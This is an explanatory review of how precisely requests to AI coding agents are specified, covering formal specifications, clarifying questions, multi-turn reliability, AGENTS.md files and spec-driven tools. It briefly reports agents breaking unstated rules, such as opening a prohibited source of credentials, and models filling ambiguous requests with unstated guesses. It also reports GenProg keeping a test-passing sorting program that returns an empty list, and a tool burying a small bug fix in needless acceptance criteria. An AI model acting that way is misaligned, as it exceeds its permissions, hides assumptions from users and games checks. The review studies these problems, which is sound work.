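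But those short programs include the solver that timed out and the compressor that crashed. Claude's first versions total 1,008 lines, and its faster final versions total 2,433. The final interpreter has 1,440 lines of code for the same 166 lines of specification. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* predicts this pattern, because much of the complexity of real code comes from making it fast, and a specification can leave that complexity out. Four programs are too few to settle the matter, and a line of Djinnlang doesn't take the same amount of work as a line of Dafny. Still, a precise specification seems to be about as long as the simplest program that meets it and much shorter than a good one.

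*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* distinguishes a specification, which corresponds to a set of possible programs, from code, which is one program in that set. The 70-line Sudoku specification, for example, describes a set that includes both Claude's solver and GPT-6 Astra's. Decades ago, computer scientists debated a related question, whether specifications should be executable. Hayes and Jones objected in 1989 that requiring this limits what a specification language can express and can lead to worse implementations. Fuchs (1992) replied in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* that people should be able to run specifications, so that users could see early on how the future software would behave. The Sudoku specification is a point in favor of Hayes and Jones, because it describes a solved grid without giving a procedure for finding one.

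Even where a specification saves no lines, it can catch mistakes that code would hide. *Djinnlang* illustrates this with a function that writes an integer as text. The specification gets each digit by dividing by a power of ten and taking the remainder after division by 10. If the programmer types 100 instead of 10, the specification requires the text "4Z" for the number 42, because Z comes 42 places after 0 in the standard numbering of characters. But the specification also contains a redundant line requiring every character to be at most "9". No text can satisfy both lines, so the existence proof fails and the programmer finds out before there is a program to run. Programmers usually avoid stating the same fact twice because the two copies may come to disagree, but *Djinnlang* recommends repetition in specifications because such a disagreement can reveal a mistake.

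Specifications also let programmers reuse a definition in reverse. Once a programmer has specified how to write an integer as text, specifying how to read one back takes only a few more lines. The result is the integer whose written form is the given text, or an error if there isn't one. With ordinary code, the programmer would have to write both functions and keep them consistent.

The main benefit is that nobody has to read the program. An agent can replace the slow Sudoku solver with a fast one, and the verifier will confirm that the answers are the same for every possible puzzle. However, the compiler takes minutes or hours and can't yet handle programs whose parts run at the same time and share data. If a model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the programmer learns only that time ran out, though this didn't happen with any of the four programs. The designers think the method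 suits software that people write once and depend on for a long time.

Gonzalez also worries that people who write specifications to save time will write them carelessly. None of this answers that worry, because a careless specification can be unambiguous and still describe the wrong thing.

### Choices worth leaving open

Djinnlang's standard is stricter than most tasks need. Lahiri's corrected specification for common elements still leaves their order open. That is an ambiguity by Djinnlang's definition, but it only matters if someone cares about the order. SQL, the database language, also leaves the order of results open unless the query specifies one, so the database can return rows in whatever order is fastest. The manager in the first section who asked for a list of lost accounts could check it against a hand count whatever order the list was in.

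A specification can also exclude too much. On one problem in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models write formal specifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the required output in such a complicated way that its specification rejected correct solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler description.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* proposes a more practical standard, which is that a specification is sufficient if the person who wants the program would be satisfied with any reasonable program that meets it. The post's example is a tool that converts miles to kilometers. Somebody has to decide whether to treat a mile as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometers, but the specification can leave this out if the person would be happy with any of the three. Whether they would be depends on how they will use the tool. A value of 1.6 is fine for deciding whether to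 walk or take the bus, but it makes a 26.2-mile marathon 41.9 kilometers, which would annoy a runner who knows that the distance is 42.2.

The post uses "reasonable" in that definition to exclude programs that no one would write in good faith, such as a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* does not exclude them. It suggests that a company imagine letting its biggest competitor write any program that meets the specification, and treat the specification as incomplete if the thought is alarming.

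Which test to use depends on how the specification will be used. A competitor would deliberately deliver the sorting program that returns an empty list, but GenProg produced it too, just by keeping whatever scored well on the tests. The harsher test is therefore the right one when an automatic check is the only check on the program before people use it. If someone who understands the task will read and try out the result, the milder test will usually be enough, and it takes much less writing.

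Leaving a choice open carries a risk even when no option is wrong. If a database has always returned rows in order of account number, somebody's spreadsheet may depend on that order, and a regenerated program that returns them in a different order can break the spreadsheet without violating the specification. Scientists who want others to reproduce an analysis also have reason to specify choices that wouldn't otherwise matter. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) suggests that publishing software only as a specification works best for small utilities that don't need continual fixes or support.

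### Precision in ordinary language

Few people will ever write a formal specification, but the same questions apply to a request in English: which inputs count, how the output depends on them, and whether every result that fits the words would be acceptable. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes between describing what a task should accomplish and describing how to verify the result. Its example of a request that does both is "solve x³ − x = 0", since anyone can substitute an answer back into the equation. But substitution can confirm that 1 is a solution without showing that 0 and −1 are missing. "Find all real solutions" would be a better request, and the check would have to include a reason why there are no more.

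Suppose a delivery company wants a script to convert a file of distances from miles to kilometers. A fairly precise request might read:

- Add a column called "km" to the file, equal to miles × 1.609344, rounded to one decimal place.
- If the distance is blank, leave "km" blank. A distance of zero is valid.
- If a distance is negative or isn't a number, stop, report the line number and don't write a new file.
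- For example, 26.2 miles becomes 42.2, and 0.03 miles becomes 0.0.
- Don't change the existing columns or the order of the rows.
- The work is done when the new file has as many rows as the old one, both examples come out as stated, and a copy of the file with "n/a" in line 12 produces an error that names line 12.

The opening line sets the units and the rounding. The lines about blank cells and bad data specify how to handle unusual cases, as the precondition and postcondition would in a formal specification. Without those lines, a script that treats "n/a" as zero would satisfy the request, and the company would find out only if someone noticed that the total was too low.

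Examples help most where people might understand the words differently. Lahiri points out that "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. An example that turns [1, 1] into [1] shows which meaning the person has in mind, whereas an example with no repeated numbers would fit both. In the delivery request, 0.03 miles is the more useful example, because someone might expect a short trip to round up to 0.1 so that it doesn't look like no trip.

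Specifying forbidden changes matters more for a coding agent than for a model that only writes text, since an agent can edit any file it has access to. The definition of done lets somebody other than the model decide whether to accept the result. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that once code is easy to produce, most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a correct result and having a dependable test for it. A vague request lets the work start immediately, but the person then has to make the same decisions one correction at a time.

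A large project needs the same parts on a larger scale. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) describes a specification for moving databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, written in structured English across 18 documents. It lists Oracle features that the new code must not use, names known pitfalls, and sets conditions for accepting the result, such as a loss of speed of at most 15%. Each document also has a register of open questions, each with an owner and a due date. The writers must record there any choice the specification doesn't settle, and whoever does the work is supposed to stop and ask instead of guessing. Even if models don't obey that instruction, the register helps the writers distinguish what they decided to leave open from what they forgot. In this project, the benefits of such detail for the models' output were uneven.

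The delivery request is also incomplete because it doesn't specify a rounding rule. A distance of 390.625 miles is exactly 628.65 kilometers, which one common rule rounds to 628.6 and another to 628.7. Djinnlang would reject the request over this ambiguity, but the delivery company can ignore it.

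## What does a model do with what a request leaves out?

Even a careful request leaves some choices open, and the model has to handle them somehow. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, gives the example of a regular expression, or regex, that matches the countries of North America. A regex is a compact formula that programs use to test whether text has a certain form. Canada, the United States and Mexico obviously belong. Including Central America would bring the total to ten, and adding the Caribbean would bring it to 23.

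A model that receives this request can respond in four ways:

- Fill the gap silently. The model returns a pattern for the three largest countries and doesn't mention the others.
- Fill the gap and say so. The model returns the same pattern with a note that it leaves out Central America and the Caribbean.
- Ask. Before writing anything, the model asks which of these regions should count.
- Refuse. The model declines to write a pattern until somebody supplies a list of countries.

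*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that models often guess what an ambiguous request means without telling the user. This is the riskiest choice because the user doesn't see an assumption to correct. If a model writes the pattern that checks addresses in a shop's order form, the shop may not discover a wrong guess until a customer in Jamaica can't enter an address.

A model can state an assumption in a few words. Stoica and colleagues suggest answering "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" by saying that the flying time between Venice, Italy, and Paris, France, is 1 hour 50 minutes. Someone who meant the train would immediately notice the word "flying". A model can also answer several readings together, such as by giving one pattern for three countries and another for 23, but such answers tend to be wordy, and three separate yes-or-no choices would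 require eight versions.

Refusing would be silly for a pattern that takes a minute to change. It makes more sense when an agent is told to delete "the old backups" but not how old they must be, and nobody is available to ask.

### How often do models ask?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested coding agents on 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 Python projects. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each issue that left out much of the detail, particularly code and error messages. An agent then received either the short version or the full one. Ideally, it would ask questions only when given the short version.

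Without encouragement, the models almost never asked questions. The researchers therefore tried several prompts, ranging from telling the agent it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a short version ("missed") and how often it asked about a full one ("needless").

| Model | Mild prompt: missed | Mild prompt: needless | Strong prompt: missed | Strong prompt: needless |
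|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. The figures cover only the first three turns, so they leave out any later questions.

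Asking questions helped a great deal in another experiment, where the prompt required them and a second model with access to the full issue played the user. Starting from the short versions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, and Llama solved 54% as many. The models' questions differed in quality. The two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions per issue. Qwen averaged six, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Llama averaged fewer than three, some of them as vague as "Are there any existing workarounds?"

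Some newer models still don't ask for missing details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions and had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, by which point an agent may have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess.

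The results also depend on the agent's instructions. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from programming exercises, instructs agents to ask whenever a task lacks critical information. A good score shows that an agent can ask useful questions, but not that it would ask any without the instruction.

### Which gaps do the most damage?

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gaps in requests. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six incomplete ones. The incomplete versions left out or blurred the goal (what to deliver), the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). In one task, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary of the file.

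Five models worked on every version with each of four harnesses, the programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its actions. The table gives the averages over 20,160 runs.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
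| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. This doesn't suggest incompetence, since nobody had told the agents about the rules. But the finished work can look fine despite the violation. In a task about directory permissions, an agent could set every permission correctly and still fail because it had opened a prohibited source of passwords or keys.

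The results for unclear goals look worse than they should because nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished. To estimate how often agents would have succeeded with answers, Huang and colleagues gave each run that asked a question the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This adjustment raises success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate for complete tasks. With missing constraints, success rises only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect.

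How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. With the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% for the other three. The same model may therefore ask questions much more often in one product than in another.

### What if the person adds the details later?

People often notice a gap in their request only when they see the first answer, and then supply the missing detail in their next message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that this made models much less reliable.

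The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving elementary math problems, and cut each into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one of the math problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't been given the melting rate might answer three hours. Once it has the rate, it must discard that answer and work out that eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

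Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97% to 68% on code. The wording of the pieces did not cause the drop, since models given all the pieces as a list in a single message scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction.

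The models could usually still do the tasks, but less consistently. Over ten attempts at the same instruction, near-best scores fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The researchers found that models tended to offer a complete solution too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. The models then kept relying on that solution after new information had contradicted it, so an unstated guess can do harm even after the person has corrected it.

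On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% when it received complete instructions in one message and 59% when it received them in pieces. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the 59% to 77%. Since a single complete message works better still, someone who has settled the details over a long exchange may do best to start a new conversation with all of them in one request.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because few real users reveal their requirements in such small pieces. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became less reliable when the researchers split instructions into only two pieces. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may recover better from a bad start.

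### Would a better model know what the person meant?

A better model can find some of the missing information itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user could tell agents which files needed changing, but only if they asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it obtained this information and 38% when it didn't. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 67% with the information and 61% without it. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, but the newer model seems to have found most of the files itself.

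If a shop's owner hasn't decided whether to sell to Jamaica, a model can't find the answer by searching the code. Prasad and colleagues point out that even a perfect model would need human judgment in such cases, because there is no standard answer to find. A more capable model could write both the three-country pattern and the 23-country pattern correctly and still have no basis for choosing between them. Access to the shop's delivery contracts might help, but only because someone had already made the decision and written it down.

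The ranking of models in *AM-Bench* also suggests that ability with complete instructions doesn't carry over to incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones. The order stayed the same after the correction for unanswered questions, so stopping to ask more often doesn't explain their low ranks.

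Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK to get the missing decision from the person. It works as follows:

1. The person describes the pattern in ordinary language.
2. A model writes several candidate patterns, usually about four.
3. Ordinary software works out pieces of text that some candidates match and others don't, and shows them to the person two at a time.
4. The person accepts or rejects each one. PICK drops a candidate after two judgments against it, and stops when one or none is left.

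Suppose the candidate patterns for North America cover three, ten and 23 countries. PICK might show "Panama" and "Jamaica". If the person accepts Panama and rejects Jamaica, that counts once against both the shortest pattern and the longest. Accepting Costa Rica and rejecting Cuba would then eliminate both, leaving the ten-country pattern. The person doesn't have to read a regex or think of the Caribbean beforehand.

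To test PICK, the researchers gave people with some knowledge of regexes four descriptions, each with four candidate patterns. One group of 50 chose by reading the patterns. Two other groups of 50 used PICK, one with the patterns on display and one without. On a puzzle about words made of the letters a and b, 22% of the readers found the right pattern, compared with 60% and 72% of the PICK users. For calendar dates, none of the candidates was correct. 26% of the readers realized this, while 70% and 66% of the PICK users eliminated all four. None of the 13 readers who said they regularly used regexes got both of these problems right. For variable names, PICK made no significant difference.

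The participants judged someone else's description, and the researchers had already determined the right answer. The study therefore shows that examples help people recognize a wrong pattern, but it doesn't test how well PICK helps people who haven't yet made up their minds, as in the North America example.

When PICK eliminates every candidate, it returns no pattern, which amounts to a refusal. *Human Judgment as a Specification*, a post about the tool, calls this useful because it shows the person that none of the model's candidates fit their judgments. The model may have misunderstood the description, or the person may have contradicted themselves.

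PICK works only with formal languages in which software can compute where two expressions differ. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a similar method for ordinary programs, ClarifyGPT, which has a model write several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and bases its questions on the cases where they behave differently. This avoids questions whose answers would change nothing, but it can still overlook a gap if all the programs make the same assumption.

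### When is a question worth asking?

Each question a model asks interrupts the person, and Prasad and colleagues warn that even simple questions become exhausting and lead to more errors as their number grows. Some benchmarks now penalize unnecessary questions. ClarifyCodeBench, which *CONTRA* uses, mixes 419 incomplete programming tasks with 80 complete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers a method's precision score.

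Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong guess would cost *W*, and a question costs *Q*. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × W > Q.

If someone wants the North America pattern to sort a list of pen pals, a wrong guess might waste two minutes. With a 30% chance of error, the expected loss is 36 seconds, about as long as it takes to read and answer a question. For the shop's order form, a wrong guess could lose the shop days of orders, so the question is clearly worth asking.

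Stating the assumption reduces *W*, because the person can correct a wrong guess before relying on it. For quick, reversible work, it is usually better than asking or guessing silently. It helps less when an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. *Q* also varies, because a question that takes seconds to answer during the day could stop an overnight job until morning. The defaults in OpenAI's data agent, described in the first section, avoid this delay.

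Developers give their models rules for handling incomplete requests, but a short rule leaves much to the model. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviors, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The list also told models to be as helpful as possible without overstepping, and to be thorough but efficient. These rules can conflict when a request is vague, because guessing is more efficient than asking but risks overstepping. OpenAI has kept revising the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a related problem in which the request contains something untrue instead of leaving something out.

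Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training, so its rules can affect how Claude handles a gap before a user gives any instructions.

Users can also add a rule about when to ask questions, though the *Ambig-SWE* results suggest that some models will ignore it or overreact. A reasonable rule for a coding agent is: "Look in the files first. Ask me about anything you can't find there that would change the result. List your other assumptions at the top of your answer." Such a rule wouldn't help much with unstated prohibitions, because an agent that doesn't know a folder is off limits has no reason to ask about it. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted actions and data access first, then the result they want, then the inputs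 the agent will need.

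## Do more detailed requests produce more reliable results?

When a request fails, the person can add a fact that the model was missing or improve the wording. Both usually make the request longer, but only the first gives the model new information. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separated the two using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken exactly one programming course.

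The prompts came from an earlier experiment in which each student saw the name and inputs of a Python function, along with three to five tests (examples of inputs and their correct results), and described in English what the function should do. A model wrote the function from that description without seeing the tests. The platform then ran the tests, and students whose code failed could revise the description. The experiment used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 in early 2023, so the students' success rates don't apply to current models, but the reasons they failed are still informative.

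### A grocery bill with too many decimals

One task was to total a grocery bill from a list of items, each with a quantity and a price, and a sales tax rate. A student told the model to multiply quantity by price for each item, add up the results, and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. The first test had six eggs at $0.99, one milk at $1.49, two loaves of bread at $3.50, and a tax of 7%:

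6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50 = 14.43

14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401

The test expected 15.44, so the code failed even though the student had described the arithmetic correctly. The student then added a sentence saying that a result with more than two decimal places should be shortened to two, and the new code passed every test.

The successful description still doesn't specify the rounding rule, just as the delivery company's request for distances in kilometers didn't. "Shorten" could also mean cutting off the extra digits, and none of the three tests for this task would reveal the difference.

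Students and teachers had often blamed such failures on a lack of technical vocabulary. To test this, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 of the prompts and made 65 kinds of substitution, such as "whole number" for "integer", changing nothing else. Two newer models, both versions of Llama 3.1, then wrote code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing the students' informal terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results. Some substitutions in the other direction made them worse, often because they changed the meaning. In Python, for example, a "set" is a different kind of data from a "list", and a function that prints its result doesn't return it to the rest of the program.

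Because only the words changed, this part of the study shows the effect of vocabulary. The evidence about missing facts is weaker. Experienced teachers listed the "clues" that a description of each task needed, such as the rounding in the grocery bill, and tagged 303 sequences of prompts, marking where students added or dropped them. Students whose final prompt contained every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. Students who entered a loop, editing the prompt and getting a failure they had already seen, succeeded 30% of the time, and most of their edits in these loops only reworded what was already there.

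Nobody added or removed clues at random, so the students who included them all may have understood the tasks better. The teachers also based their lists of clues partly on successful prompts, which makes some connection between clues and success almost inevitable. But in cases like the grocery bill, where the missing fact exactly matches the failed test, it is hard to think of a better explanation for the failure than the omission.

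A prompt can also fail when it contains all the necessary facts. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a table called `planets` and said to add an entry's mass "if the key is a planet". The model's code checked whether each key was in `planets`, which was true of every key, so the condition excluded nothing.

### Requirements that models meet anyway

A current model might round a grocery bill to the nearest cent without being told to, because bills are normally rounded that way. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of them, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20.

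In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as putting a summary at the beginning, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travelers about the weather. Prompt writers can also easily forget these requirements, since a few trial runs may never bring up the situation.

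Newer versions of a model didn't always guess unstated requirements as well as older ones. When the researchers moved prompts to a newer version of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

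Stating every requirement also caused problems, because the models met a smaller share of them when there were more. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. GPT-4o therefore missed nearly three requirements per response, whereas at 98.7% it would have missed about one every four responses. A few requirements conflicted, but the models also did worse on others for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

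So stating a requirement usually helps the model meet it, but can make the model more likely to miss others. Both models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may handle longer lists of requirements.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file of instructions in a project's repository, the store of its code and past versions. Agents load this file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. It typically includes the team's conventions, the commands for running tests and an overview of the code.

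*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files for coding agents. The success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the files than without, which could be chance, and costs rose by up to 19%. Files the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by two percentage points on these tasks and by half a point on 300 tasks from better-known projects. Those drops could also be chance, but the files clearly raised costs, by 20 to 23%.

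The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. But project overviews didn't help them find the relevant files sooner, presumably because agents can find them by searching.

These results are weaker evidence against the files than they seem. A task counted as a success if the code passed its tests, but a file can also be useful if it gets agents to follow a team's conventions. The researchers had also rewritten the task descriptions to make them precise, which left less missing information for the files to supply.

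Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models and found no clear gain either. Across 15 tasks, Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. Across 17 tasks, OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8% without a file and 56.9% with one. Khatri calculates that an experiment this small would often miss even a 30-point difference, so the percentages are weak evidence.

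The individual failures are more useful. In one task, the correct solution refreshed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then retried it. No general guide to the project would have prevented this. Khatri attributes the failure to a lack of skill, but a sentence in the request saying when to refresh the token might have prevented it.

One file did change how an agent worked, by warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 24% sooner. This comes from only five tasks, but the effect is easy to understand, because an agent without the warning has to wait for the tests to learn that they are slow.

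It may also help explain why studies disagree about how these files affect the time agents take and the text they produce. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the files cut the average time per task from 163 to 130 seconds and the amount of text the agents produced by 20%. A file can save time by steering an agent away from slow commands, but any extra checks it asks for will add time.

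Prohibitions may be especially useful. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a study in which they were the only rules that improved performance on their own. Rules chosen at random did about as well as rules chosen by people. The benefit of prohibitions fits the finding by Huang and colleagues, described in the previous section, that agents rarely ask about rules they have no reason to suspect exist.

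Research cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that the length and layout of a rule file hardly affect whether agents follow it, but that agents comply less as they write more code within a session. The result on length seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. The results may differ because only a few rules in a long file apply to any one task, whereas a model writing a product description has to satisfy most of its 19 requirements at once.

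### Agreeing on a specification first

In specification-driven development, a person and a coding agent agree on a written specification before the agent writes any code. Two well-known tools for this are Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit. The method has spread quickly since 2025. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in public repositories, 92% of them first saved in 2026.

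Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes Kiro's workflow, which produces a separate document at each of the first three steps:

1. Requirements. Kiro turns the request into short descriptions of what a user wants to do, with conditions for accepting the result. A note-taking app might have the condition "GIVEN a note edited on two offline devices, WHEN both reconnect, THEN the app keeps both versions."
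2. Design. This covers the program's components, its data, how it handles errors and how to test it.
3. Tasks. Each item in this list refers back to the requirements it serves.
4. Code. The agent works through the tasks, and the person can review the changes after each one.

Spec Kit has similar steps but starts with a "constitution", a set of principles that apply to every change to the project. In both tools, the person should correct each document before the agent goes on to the next.

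There is little controlled evidence that more detailed requests produce more reliable results. *CodeSpec* (2026) compares five agents that use the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to add features to existing software. One of them, also called CodeSpec, works from executable specifications. The table shows the results on 200 tasks.

| Agent | Tests passed | Tasks fully solved | Average cost per task |
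|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |
| RTADev | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 |
| OpenHands | 37.1% | 18 | $0.11 |

CodeSpec ranked first, but it fully solved only three more tasks than Mini-SWE-Agent, at almost twice the cost. On a 100-task version of the same benchmark, it solved fewer tasks than Mini-SWE-Agent (17 versus 24). The agents differ in more than their use of specifications, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

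*Spec Kit Agents* (2026) tests an addition to Spec Kit that makes agents consult the existing code at each stage. On 300 standard programming issues, the addition raised the success rate from 56.5% to 58.2%, a gain of about five issues. Both versions used specifications, so the result doesn't show that specifications help. The blog post *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a system called WiseSpec solved 13.17% more issues by correcting the specification while keeping the model and tools the same. If that holds up, the quality of a specification matters as well as whether there is one.

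*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same connection in 114 existing public projects, scoring their specifications on ten qualities, such as whether requirements were unambiguous and checkable. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of the recorded changes in the projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. But the number of bugs per thousand lines of code was nearly the same, at 0.235 and 0.248. The projects with better specifications also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3. A larger team may write better documents and also add more features, which lowers the share of changes that are bug fixes even if the number of bugs stays the same.

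Practitioners' reports are mostly favorable. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who used the method, eight of whom had built tools for it. Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team compared the method with ordinary prompting and wrote on Reddit that the method took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens. After months of use, the team said it couldn't prove that the method had improved the code.

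The extra text can get in the way, as Böckeler found when she tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. With Spec Kit, the agent wrote useful notes about existing classes, then mistook the notes for instructions and created the classes again. She found the documents so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed code. Both tools have probably changed since she tried them.

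Some of the most impressive numbers were reported without a comparison. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which 31 rounds of checking led to 201 fixes before a person ran the program. That suggests the checking was worthwhile, but without a comparison we can't tell whether an agent working without a specification would have made more or fewer mistakes.

Claims by vendors and consultants deserve even more caution. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) repeats a claim that Spec Kit cuts the preparation of requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to 15 minutes of human effort, plus the agent's running time. It notes that no independent academic study had evaluated Spec Kit as of April 2026. Writing the documents faster also doesn't show that the software is better. In *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?*, the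 consultancy EY promises delivery times "up to 50%" shorter, which describes the best case rather than the average.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from the person working out what they want before the agent starts. If so, a person could get that benefit without a special tool. The early adopters in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) did settle purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment in which one group writes a specification and gives it to the agent, a second writes one but withholds it, and a third writes none. If the first two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from working out the request rather than from giving the agent the specification. For now, the evidence for writing a short specification for large or risky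 work is much stronger than the evidence for producing a set of documents for every change.

### Tests as a way to state what you want

In the grocery-bill task, the student's description didn't say that the answer should have two decimals, but the first test made this clear, since 14.43 × 1.07 is 15.4401 and the expected answer was 15.44. The platform showed the tests to the student but not to the model. With both the description and the tests, the model might have succeeded on the first attempt.

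*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) presents TiCoder, a system that uses tests to find out what the user means. Like PICK in the previous section, it asks about cases where the model's candidate programs disagree, but its questions are tests that the user approves or rejects. In an example from Lahiri, the user asks for the elements that two lists share and rejects a test whose expected result repeats an element.

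In a study with 15 professional programmers, participants judged the model's code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort. TiCoder's designers also tested it on a larger scale, with four models and a simulated user that always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems solved by a model's first program rose by 46 percentage points on average. Real users would probably gain less, because they sometimes approve the wrong test.

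Tests are useful alongside a description but are a poor replacement for one. Some students in the grocery-bill study put the expected answers in their prompts and got code that passed the tests but was useless for any other input. It also matters that a person approves the tests, because an agent that writes the specification, the code and the tests can repeat a single misunderstanding in all three.

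### Choosing what to include

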